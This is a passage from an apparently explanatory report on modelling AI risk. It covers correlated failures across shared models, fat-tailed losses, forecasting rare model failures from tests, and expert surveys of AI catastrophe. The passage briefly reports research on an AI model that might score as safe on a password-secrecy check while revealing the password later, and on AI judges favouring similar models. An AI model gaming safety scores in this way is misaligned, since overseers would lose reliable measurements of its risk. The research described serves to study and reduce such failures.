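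These figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real warehouses. Perrier chose the inputs, including the rare severe failures in the AI stages, so the simulation can't show that AI causes such failures. It also doesn't isolate the effect of shared causes, because the distributions for the separate stages differ between the cases with and without AI. The Gaussian copula makes joint extremes comparatively rare, which suggests that the bad results in the copula version come mostly from severe failures in single stages. The total also seems to mix a forecasting error with times, since the average of about 13 without AI equals a mean error of zero plus mean picking and delivery times of about 10 and 3. Forecasting too low would therefore apparently reduce the total.

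A more informative experiment would keep the stages the same and change only the links between them. The copula table for the bank's losses makes this comparison for two quantities, and it would be easy to add the same comparison to a simulation of a whole business.

### Evidence that AI failures share causes

Whether these methods matter for AI depends on how often its failures are linked. The clearest reason to expect links is that many people use the same models. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used one AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. They also cite a report in which Google found hacking groups using its Gemini model for tasks ranging from researching targets to avoiding detection. These are cases of deliberate misuse, so they are weak evidence of how often many users would suffer the same accident, but they show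 one AI product contributing to harm in many places.

Sharing a model across firms can make many of them fail at once without changing the average number of failures. Imagine 20 banks, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average one bank fails each year, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, five or more banks fail in the same year about once in 390 years. If a single fault in a shared model causes all the failures, all 20 banks fail together once in 20 years. When safeguards share a fault, the average amount of harm rises, because harm happens only when all of them fail.

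Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that a model acting as a judge favours answers from models similar to itself, which is a concern when one AI system is used to check another.

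A forecaster can't use the 60 percent figure directly in the beta-factor formula. It measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, but the forecaster needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is. The figure also comes from test questions, which differ from payments. The studies are good evidence that buying checks from three companies doesn't make the checks independent, but a bank would still have to measure the size of the effect in its own errors.

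Capabilities also tend to rise together. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues call them "likely highly correlated" across the steps of an attack, though they offer an example and no measurements. This correlation can change a forecast substantially. If an attack needs five steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. A new model that raises one step to 60 percent makes the attack 1.2 times as likely to succeed, while one that raises all five to 60 percent makes it about 2.5 times as likely.

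A shared cause can even affect the forecast. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when language models replace human experts, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A model that doesn't recognise a certain kind of payment error might miss it when used as a check, and then, when used as a forecaster, underestimate the probability that the check will miss it.

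### Whether modelling the links is worth it

Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also criticise the usual assumption of independence, but they argue for keeping models small. Ten quantities have 45 possible links between them, and describing those links may require new numbers so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose. Participants at the workshop also doubted that more complex models were justified when the data were so poor, since the extra detail could make the results look more accurate than they were.

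People who guess 45 correlations one at a time can easily produce a mathematically impossible set. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who says A and C are unrelated has therefore contradicted the other two answers.

Leaving the links out amounts to estimating that β, the share of the checks' misses that are shared, is exactly zero, which hardly anyone would defend. Suppose experts can say only that β is between 1 and 30 percent. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.30 a year, a fifteenfold range. Assuming independence gives a single figure of 0.01, which is below that range and looks more precise only because it leaves out the uncertainty about β.

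Analysts can also link the ten quantities through one hidden factor, instead of assuming no links or estimating all 45. Experts estimate how strongly each quantity follows the factor, and multiplying two of these strengths gives the correlation between those two quantities. If one follows the factor with a strength of 0.8 and another with 0.5, their correlation is 0.4. This method needs only ten numbers, which can't contradict each other, but it will miss a link that affects only two or three quantities.

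When even ten numbers are too many to estimate, an analyst can calculate the result twice, assuming first no links between failures and then complete links, and stop if both results lead to the same decision. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues similarly recommended stating the limits of knowledge and quantifying only the bounds where the data were inadequate.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models can be useful even if their totals are wrong, as long as they agree on which safeguards work best. That is often true, but a risk model that ignores shared causes can also rank the safeguards wrongly. Suppose the bank must choose between adding a fourth check that runs on the same AI model as the other three and making the existing checks independent. In a risk model that assumes independence, the fourth check appears to cut failures from 0.01 to 0.001 a year, and the other option appears to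 have no effect because the checks are already treated as independent. If a tenth of the misses are in fact shared, the fourth check cuts failures only from 0.107 to 0.101 a year, while making the existing checks independent cuts them to 0.01.

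## Estimating the largest losses and the rarest system failures

Shared causes affect how often failures happen, but the expected loss also depends on how much each failure costs, and past failures can be a poor guide to that. If a few very large losses make up most of the average loss, an analyst who has seen only ordinary losses will underestimate that average. Tests of an AI model can similarly miss its worst response, which may come from a kind of input they didn't include.

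### Why a typical loss says little about the average

Analysts often describe a fat tail with a Pareto distribution. If no loss is smaller than $1 million, and x is a loss in millions of dollars, then

P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^α.

The tail exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. Losses above $10 million are a hundredth as common as losses above $1 million when α is 2, and a tenth as common when α is 1. The median loss is 2^(1/α) times the minimum loss, and the mean is α ÷ (α − 1) times the minimum loss if α is greater than 1.

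| Tail exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of the mean from the largest 1% of losses | Losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.3 | $1.7 million | $4.3 million | 35% | 1 in 7,900 |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 66% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.0 | $2 million | Infinite | – | 1 in 1,000 |

Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median loss by less than a fifth but makes the mean almost four times as large. With an exponent of 1.1, about 93 percent of losses are smaller than the mean, and the largest one in a million account for more than a quarter of the mean. A bank could therefore record hundreds of failures without learning much about the mean loss.

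Estimating the exponent first helps, but the mean loss can still be very uncertain. With n losses from a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the standard error of the usual estimate of α is about α ÷ √n. If 36 losses give an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is 0.2, so the range within one standard error is 1.0 to 1.4. If the minimum loss is $1 million, the mean loss is $3.5 million at an exponent of 1.4 and infinite at 1.0.

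### How a spreading failure produces a fat tail

Fat tails arise easily when damage multiplies. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) explain why in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a paper prompted by forecasts of COVID-19. A small error in an epidemic's growth rate becomes a very large error in the number of deaths. They show that if the growth rate follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the epidemic's final size has a fat Pareto tail.

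The same mathematics applies if the growth rate is fixed and the duration varies. Suppose that a fault in the payments agent costs $1 million at first, and that the total doubles every hour as the fault spreads from bank to bank. Someone eventually stops it, and is equally likely to do so in any given minute, however long it has been spreading. The losses follow a Pareto distribution with

α = 1 ÷ (0.693 × average hours until someone stops it),

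where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If stopping the fault takes an hour on average, the exponent is 1.44 and the mean loss is $3.3 million. If it takes 80 minutes, the mean is $13 million. At 90 minutes the exponent falls below 1 and the mean becomes infinite, although the median is still only $2.1 million.

Real losses can't be infinite, because the banks have a limited amount of money, but the average loss then depends heavily on the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, raising that maximum from $1 trillion to $10 trillion roughly triples the average. An analyst who knows exactly how often the fault occurs and has accurate records of ordinary cases could still be wrong about the expected loss by a large factor.

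### The case against a single number

Taleb and colleagues argue that forecasting a single number for a fat-tailed quantity violates both common sense and probability theory. Forecasting an average relies on the law of large numbers, by which the average of a sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. If the tail's exponent is 1 or less, the true average isn't finite. If the exponent is between 1 and 2, the sample average may settle so slowly that nobody will ever have enough data. To be cautious, they treat anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

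To illustrate the problem, they use a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.13, which matches the rule that 20 percent of cases account for 80 percent of the total. Averaging 10¹⁴ observations from this distribution is about as reliable as averaging 30 from a normal distribution. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, repeats the same thresholds, but Cirillo wrote that part, so it isn't independent support.

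Forecasting a probability instead of an average avoids some of these difficulties. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme event can't distort it the way one extreme loss can distort an average. Taleb and colleagues accept this, but consider such forecasts nearly useless for managing risk because they don't indicate how bad the event would be. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1 percent chance of a loss above $100 million. The average loss beyond that level is $300 million if the exponent is 1.5 and $1.1 billion if it is 1.1, but the forecast is the same in both cases.

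Taleb and colleagues recommend extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the largest observations separately instead of fitting one curve to all the data. The Netherlands, for example, designs its dykes for sea levels higher than any on record. Taleb and colleagues also argue that when harm can multiply and threaten a whole system, people should ask for evidence that something is safe before they accept it. They restrict this rule to risks of that kind, since otherwise any frightening claim could justify precautions.

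Their criticism of averages is convincing, but their alternative is hard to apply to AI catastrophes because nobody has a record of large AI disasters from which to estimate a tail. Dutch engineers have long records of sea levels, and researchers have records of past pandemics. For AI, the exponent would have to come from other kinds of disaster or from expert judgement.

### A reply from forecasting researchers

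Taleb and colleagues also called superforecasting tournaments a "masquerade" when used to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant for that. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon have a clear outcome, and the organisers chose events they thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues see no conflict between improving those forecasts and preparing for disasters.

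A forecaster's accuracy is separate from a decision-maker's choice of when to raise an alarm. A more accurate forecaster can detect the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. In one example, which uses hypothetical curves based on earlier tournaments, ordinary forecasters and superforecasters both detect half of the real threats, but ordinary forecasters also raise alarms for 31 percent of the false threats, compared with 16 percent for superforecasters. Policymakers are left to judge how many false alarms to accept in return for missing fewer disasters, which depends on their values.

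The same curves show that superforecasters' extra skill helps less when someone wants to miss almost no real threats. To detect 99 percent of real threats, ordinary forecasters must raise an alarm about 96 percent of the false ones, and superforecasters about 90 percent. If 1,000 possible disasters included one real one, ordinary forecasters would raise roughly 960 false alarms and superforecasters roughly 900. The extra skill is worth having, but neither group would help much in deciding which disaster to prepare for. The curves also come from questions about fairly common events, so they may be too optimistic for rare ones.

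Tetlock and colleagues admit that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. But they argue that precaution also depends on probabilities, even if people don't state them. People can imagine a worst case for genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator, and no government has the resources to prevent every such case, so choosing which ones to take seriously requires judging how likely they are. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a sensible US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1 to 10 percent.

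Both sides are right about different parts of the calculation. For the payments agent, a good forecaster might estimate the chance that a fault spreads beyond one bank. That estimate would help in deciding whether to install a faster way to stop such a fault, but it would not give the average loss. If the forecaster also estimated the chances of losses above $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, those three estimates would imply a tail exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, each probability would be about 32 times smaller than the previous one, and with an exponent of 1.1, it would be about 13 times smaller.

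### How AI risk models treat large losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that the damage per cyberattack probably has a fat tail. The researchers ask experts how uncertain they are about an average, and say that people find it hard to intuitively judge how large and how likely extreme events are.

The PERT curve used for damage adds to the difficulty because it has a maximum value. The researchers wanted a maximum to rule out impossible results, but it can also rule out possible ones. Suppose that damage follows the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, and that an expert bases her answers on individual attacks. She correctly says that the most likely loss is $1 million and that 95 percent of losses are below $15 million. A PERT curve that starts at $1 million and matches both answers ends at about $33 million and has a mean of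 $6.3 million. The true mean is $11 million, and one loss in 46 is above the curve's maximum.

The same procedure is much more accurate if the exponent is 1.5. The PERT curve then has a mean of about $3.4 million, compared with a true mean of $3 million. The procedure is therefore reasonable for many ordinary losses, but an analyst who doesn't know the exponent can't tell from the expert's range whether the estimated mean is roughly right or much too low.

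Replacing the experts with a language model may make the tails of the forecasts thinner. In the one scenario that both estimated, the experts' tails became heavier as they considered more capable AI, which makes sense because they had never seen attacks with such systems. The language model's estimates showed no clear pattern and stayed closer to the middle. The other eight scenarios relied on the language model for the effects of AI, so they may understate the largest losses even if their estimates of typical losses are realistic.

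### Policy limits and losses that arrive together

An insurer can protect itself from much of the uncertainty about the tail by limiting what it pays on each policy. If it covers losses from the payments agent up to $10 million each, the average payment per claim is $2.4 million with an exponent of 1.5 and $3.1 million with an exponent of 1.1. Without the limit, the averages would be $3 million and $11 million. With the limit, even an exponent slightly below 1 would add only a few hundred thousand dollars to the $3.1 million average. The bank still has to pay whatever the insurer doesn't.

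Limits on individual policies give less protection when many claims share a cause. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. It expects ten claims a year whether or not they are linked. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in a year less than once in 500 years. If they all come from one fault in a shared AI model, it will receive none in most years and all 1,000 together about once a century. Those 1,000 claims would cost around $3 billion if the exponent is 1.1.

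The average yearly payment is about $31 million in both cases, so an insurer that looks only at the average will miss the danger of running out of money. Taleb and colleagues point out that insurers instead use expected shortfall, the average of losses beyond some threshold. To calculate it for AI, an insurer would need to know which customers use the same model, including those that use it through another company's software. The insurer could also cap total payments from one cause, or exclude such failures, as most insurers did with terrorism after 2001. Either choice would shift the largest losses to the banks or the government.

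### The tail implied by expert forecasts

A person who gives probabilities for both a moderate disaster and a much larger one implicitly describes a tail, the part of a distribution that covers rare, large losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* allows a rough calculation of this tail because its 2026 survey panel answered questions about both sizes of disaster. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

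The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The median expert gave this a 1 percent chance of happening by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Ten percent of the world's 8.2 billion people is 820 million, about 16 million times the 50 deaths in the other question.

To compare the answers, it helps to convert each probability P into an expected number of events, −ln(1 − P), because a 62 percent chance of at least one event allows for the possibility of several. The results are 0.97 for the smaller event, and 0.010 or 0.051 for the larger one. If both lie on the same Pareto tail, then

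α = ln(0.97 ÷ 0.010) ÷ ln(820 million ÷ 50) ≈ 0.27

for slow progress, and about 0.18 for rapid progress. The table shows what other exponents would imply if the 62 percent figure is right.

| Tail exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase in deaths on frequency | Chance by 2050 that at least 10% of people die |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times rarer | 1 in 17 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times rarer | 1 in 4,200 |
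| 0.27 | 1.9 times rarer | 1% |
| 0.18 | 1.5 times rarer | 5% |

These tails are extremely fat. Taleb and colleagues cite an estimate that the exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1, which they already consider alarming. The panel therefore doesn't appear to neglect extremes.

The calculation is crude because the two questions define harm differently. The 62 percent includes events that would cost $100 billion but kill nobody, so the chance of 50 deaths must be lower. If that chance were 31 percent, the exponents would fall to about 0.22 and 0.12. The question about the deaths of 10 percent of people could include deaths from several linked events over five years. If only a tenth of the probability for that question came from single events, the exponents would rise to about 0.41 and 0.32, which would still be very low.

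There are other reasons not to treat 0.2 or 0.3 as a measured property of AI disasters. The figures for the larger catastrophe assume either slow or rapid progress, while the 62 percent figure assumes neither. The medians may come from different people. A loss of control over AI might kill hundreds of millions of people in a way that has little in common with a faulty power grid, in which case no single curve would describe both. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt safeguards before a catastrophe could become that large, which would make the tail thinner.

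Some people may also be reluctant to give probabilities well below 1 percent, which would give their forecasts fatter tails than their actual beliefs. This reluctance can't fully explain the fat tails, because the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance of the larger catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. Small differences in these probabilities matter, since lowering the 2050 figure from 1 to 0.5 percent would reduce the expected number of deaths by at least four million.

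A separate panel of experts gave 18 of MIT's 24 risks a mean probability above 10 percent of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations take no further precautions. Catastrophe here includes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but also harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, so the survey provides little information about the probability of very high death tolls. Neither result shows that the probabilities are accurate. Experts could consider extreme outcomes in general and still overlook a particular chain of failures.

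### Predicting the worst response from ordinary tests

When researchers have a working AI model, they can estimate its rarest failures by measuring how close it comes to failing. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million leads a chatbot to help with something dangerous. A test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses after release would include about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 for forecasting failures like these.

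The method needs a risk score that is informative even when nothing goes wrong. For a language model, researchers can calculate the probability p that it gives a particular bad response to each prompt, and convert it into the score −ln(−ln p). They then estimate what fraction of prompts would exceed each of the highest scores. In a test of M prompts, the estimate is 1 ÷ (M + 1) for the highest score, 2 ÷ (M + 1) for the second-highest, and so on. They plot the logarithm of these fractions against the scores, draw a straight line through the ten or so points with the highest scores, and extend it to scores that far fewer prompts would exceed.

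For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a score above −3, which means p is above about 2 in a billion, and one prompt in 1,000 has a score above −2.5, which means p is above about 5 in a million. The score rose by 0.5 when prompts became ten times rarer. One prompt in a million is three more tenfold steps away, so the line predicts a score of −1. That corresponds to a 6.6 percent chance of the bad response, far higher than in any test.

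Researchers can also estimate how often rare failures happen by testing more of the inputs likely to cause them, then correcting for how unusual those inputs are. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that this can be accurate, but it requires causing many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

### Why the forecasts were too low

The line is accurate only if the highest scores continue in the same pattern and the tests include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. The forecast will be too low if scores rise faster than the line among rarer prompts. The same is true if users discover a kind of attack that the test lacks, since results on ordinary prompts may not help predict how the model responds to it. A test set can closely resemble real use by the usual measures and still give a very misleading forecast of the worst case, because the few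 inputs in a million that could cause the worst failures hardly affect those measures.

Random error in the test tends to push the forecast in the other direction. The highest score is, on average, rarer than the method assumes, so the extended line rises too quickly. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, whereas the other errors depend on how the model behaves.

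A test of the method used real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. A response counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models came from two families and faced similar prompts, so the results are not eleven independent pieces of evidence. Still, they are worrying because random error alone would usually have made the forecasts too high.

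In one example, the researchers used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050 others. The forecast probability was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second group was only about eight times as large. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but it wasn't the worst they found. A company that tests a million prompts before billions of uses has to extrapolate much further. The failure being forecast, an offensive first word, was fairly simple, and the errors could be smaller or larger for a chain of actions by an agent.

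### Training a model to fail more predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting formula can't help if common inputs carry no information about rare ones, so they propose changing the AI model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test group and a large group that represents real use. They forecast the worst scores in the large group from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

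A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for instance by failing more often on the ordinary tests. Training without protection against this improved the forecasts but raised the highest probability of a failure from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. The researchers' main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a score. This doesn't guarantee safety, since lowering the risk on one input can raise it on another, so they also measured the risk after training.

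They tried the method on a game in which a language model had to keep a password secret, and on an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. In both cases they made the dangerous inputs so rare that the small test group usually contained none.

| Method | Password game: squared error divided by | Grid: squared error divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | Less than 6 | 6 |
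| Training the model only to perform better or more safely | Less than 6 | 15 |
| Training for predictable failures | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable failures, then correcting the forecast | About 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error is about an eightfold reduction in typical error. In the password game, the new training also lowered the worst risk about as much as ordinary safety training did. On the grid, the new training alone improved forecasts no more than training the agent to perform well did. It did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts. Correcting the forecasts of the agent trained only to perform well improved them by a factor of 26, half the improvement from combining the new training with correction.

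Results on the WildChat prompts were more modest. Early attempts at training ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version kept those replies normal and divided the total squared error by 3.2, so the typical error fell to a little more than half its original size. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 groups of prompts kept out of training.

A model might also learn to score as safe without becoming safe. The password score covered only the first word or part of a word in each reply, so a model could have scored well by revealing the password later. The researchers therefore checked longer replies from models with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the model trained for predictable failures revealed it in none.

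This evidence is promising for small models and simple failures. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the new inputs were of the same kinds as in training. Forecasts still improved when the test prompts were milder than those the model would later face, but only because the training had included the harsher prompts. Training can't include attacks that nobody has imagined, so this method has the same gap as an incomplete list of scenarios.

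For the payments agent, an analyst would also need to score the three checks together. The analyst could calculate the probability that each check misses a given test error, multiply the three probabilities, repeat this for every test error, and extrapolate from the highest products. Forecasting each check's worst miss rate separately and multiplying the results would assume that the same error is hardest for all three. Multiplying their average miss rates would ignore their tendency to miss the same errors. In the earlier example with unfamiliar errors, the product is 0.55³, or 17 percent, for an unfamiliar error and about 1 in 8,000 for a familiar one. A test with only familiar errors would not reveal this difference.

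## Asking experts for small probabilities and combining their answers

Researchers can extrapolate from test scores only if they have a working AI system to test. They have to ask experts about much of what else goes into a forecast, such as whether most banks will come to depend on one model. Many of the right answers are probably far below 1 percent, and people find it hard to estimate how far below.

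### One question, two very different answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of global disasters and tried to persuade one another. The institute also asked several hundred members of the public some of the same questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

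The median member of the public gave a 5 percent chance that humans would be extinct by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that AI would cause their extinction. The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The estimated chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, though nobody had learned anything new about the dangers. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that lowers the expected deaths from 410 million to about 550.

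The later survey included the examples and asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Either change could have lowered the answers. People may treat 1 percent as the smallest sensible answer when asked for a percentage, because very small chances are awkward to write that way (1 in 15 million is 0.0000067 percent). They may also pick a number from the list of rare events they are shown. To separate the two effects, researchers could show one group the examples but ask for percentages, and ask another group for odds without showing any examples.

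Karger's team tried removing the examples with the lowest probabilities. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no idea how small the probability was, or wanted to say it was as small as possible. Either way, the researcher who wrote the list largely determined their answer, so the lower median isn't necessarily more accurate than the higher one.

### Whether experts have the same problem

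At the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the effect to be smaller in both groups, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with odds. That is plausible, but the mechanics who judged car faults also knew their subject, and they still moved less than half of the missing share into "other".

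Avital Morris, a researcher at the institute, says people usually treat the probability of a very unlikely event as zero, but give the event too much weight when asked to think about it. Everyone who takes a survey about extinction is asked to think about it. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15 percent.

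Reference points can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was fairly close. This was one person answering one question, though, and lightning happened to be a good comparison, whereas nobody knows what to compare with an AI catastrophe.

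Questions like this let researchers test methods without waiting for a catastrophe, because the answers are known. Karger mentions a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate low probabilities than others. He warns that only a few hundred people had taken part at that point and that the result might not hold up. The institute doesn't appear to have published the final results, so there is still no tested format to recommend. Morris also describes plans to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves on very small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer.

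Research on presenting risks to the public offers some guidance in the meantime. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for probabilities below 1 percent, where percentages would need decimals. It advises against comparing odds with different denominators, because some readers see 1 in 700 as more likely than 1 in 500. An analyst studying the payments agent could therefore ask every question in the form "out of 100,000 banks in one year". Asking for the same probability as a percentage would also help. If a forecaster's two answers differ by a factor of ten, the analyst should treat that gap as part of the uncertainty.

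### The tournament's forecasts about AI

The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Rose Hadshar and the institute give these medians, in which the experts are those who specialised in AI:

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
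| A catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| A catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| A catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and are now mainly useful as a record of what people thought then. The groups differ most, proportionally, on the nearest date, 2030, for which the experts' estimate is 35 times the superforecasters'. For 2100, it is less than six times as large.

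Months of debate did little to bring the groups together. Karger says the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 began at 0.5 percent and the experts' at 6 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The change was statistically significant if each person's forecast counted as independent, but Karger distrusts that test, partly because participants were also following the same news.

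In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, their estimates had hardly changed. But when asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, which a single question about risk by 2100 would not reveal.

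It is hard to say which group to trust. The superforecasters had better records, but they earned them on questions about more ordinary events. The experts knew more about AI, but people who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to specialise in its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-term questions, so those results don't settle the matter.

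### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, several times a year. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median forecast for the AI-driven disaster described earlier (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050) was 70 percent among superforecasters, 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this smaller kind of disaster, whereas in 2022 they had been much less worried than experts about the largest kind.

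Experts and superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, and a 50 percent chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' median probability that it happens at all gives roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

The threshold of 50 deaths is much lower than the threshold of $100 billion. Even if each death counted as a $10 million loss, 50 deaths would come to $500 million, or 1/200 of $100 billion. Most of the 62 percent may therefore come from accidents about as deadly as a bad train crash, so that figure is not the probability of a $100 billion loss.

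The panel forecast the chance of a catastrophe as large as those in the tournament's questions under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
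|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Neither row is the experts' overall estimate, which would require a probability for each scenario and a forecast of the risk if progress falls between the two.

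The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of one by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. In a scenario of slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent. Some respondents gave AI a large share because they thought it would play a part in almost any future catastrophe. Others counted the main non-AI dangers separately. The two groups may have agreed about how likely an engineered pandemic is but disagreed about whether to count it as AI-related if its makers had used a chatbot.

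A question's exact wording can decide other answers too. Experts gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### The Delphi study

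*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of MIT's survey of 272 experts. The survey, held in three rounds in late 2025, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This lets people learn from colleagues without deferring to whoever is most senior. According to MIT, the panel included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk in banks and other large companies.

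For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percent probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The top level covered catastrophes as described earlier, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The experts did this for a "business as usual" future, in which governments and companies take no further AI-specific precautions, and for a future in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones.

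Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons. Competition between developers or states had a mean of 16.6 percent. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 stayed above 5 percent.

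These figures are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues say they are not calibrated frequencies. An average can also be far from what a typical expert thinks. If nine experts give 2 percent and a tenth gives 90 percent, the mean is 10.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, but it doesn't show that the true probability is likely to lie in that range.

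The definition of a catastrophe is another difficulty. If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to measure, and that small changes in the definitions could move some risks above or below 10 percent. Two experts could both answer 10 percent when one was thinking mainly of stock-market losses and the other of a pandemic.

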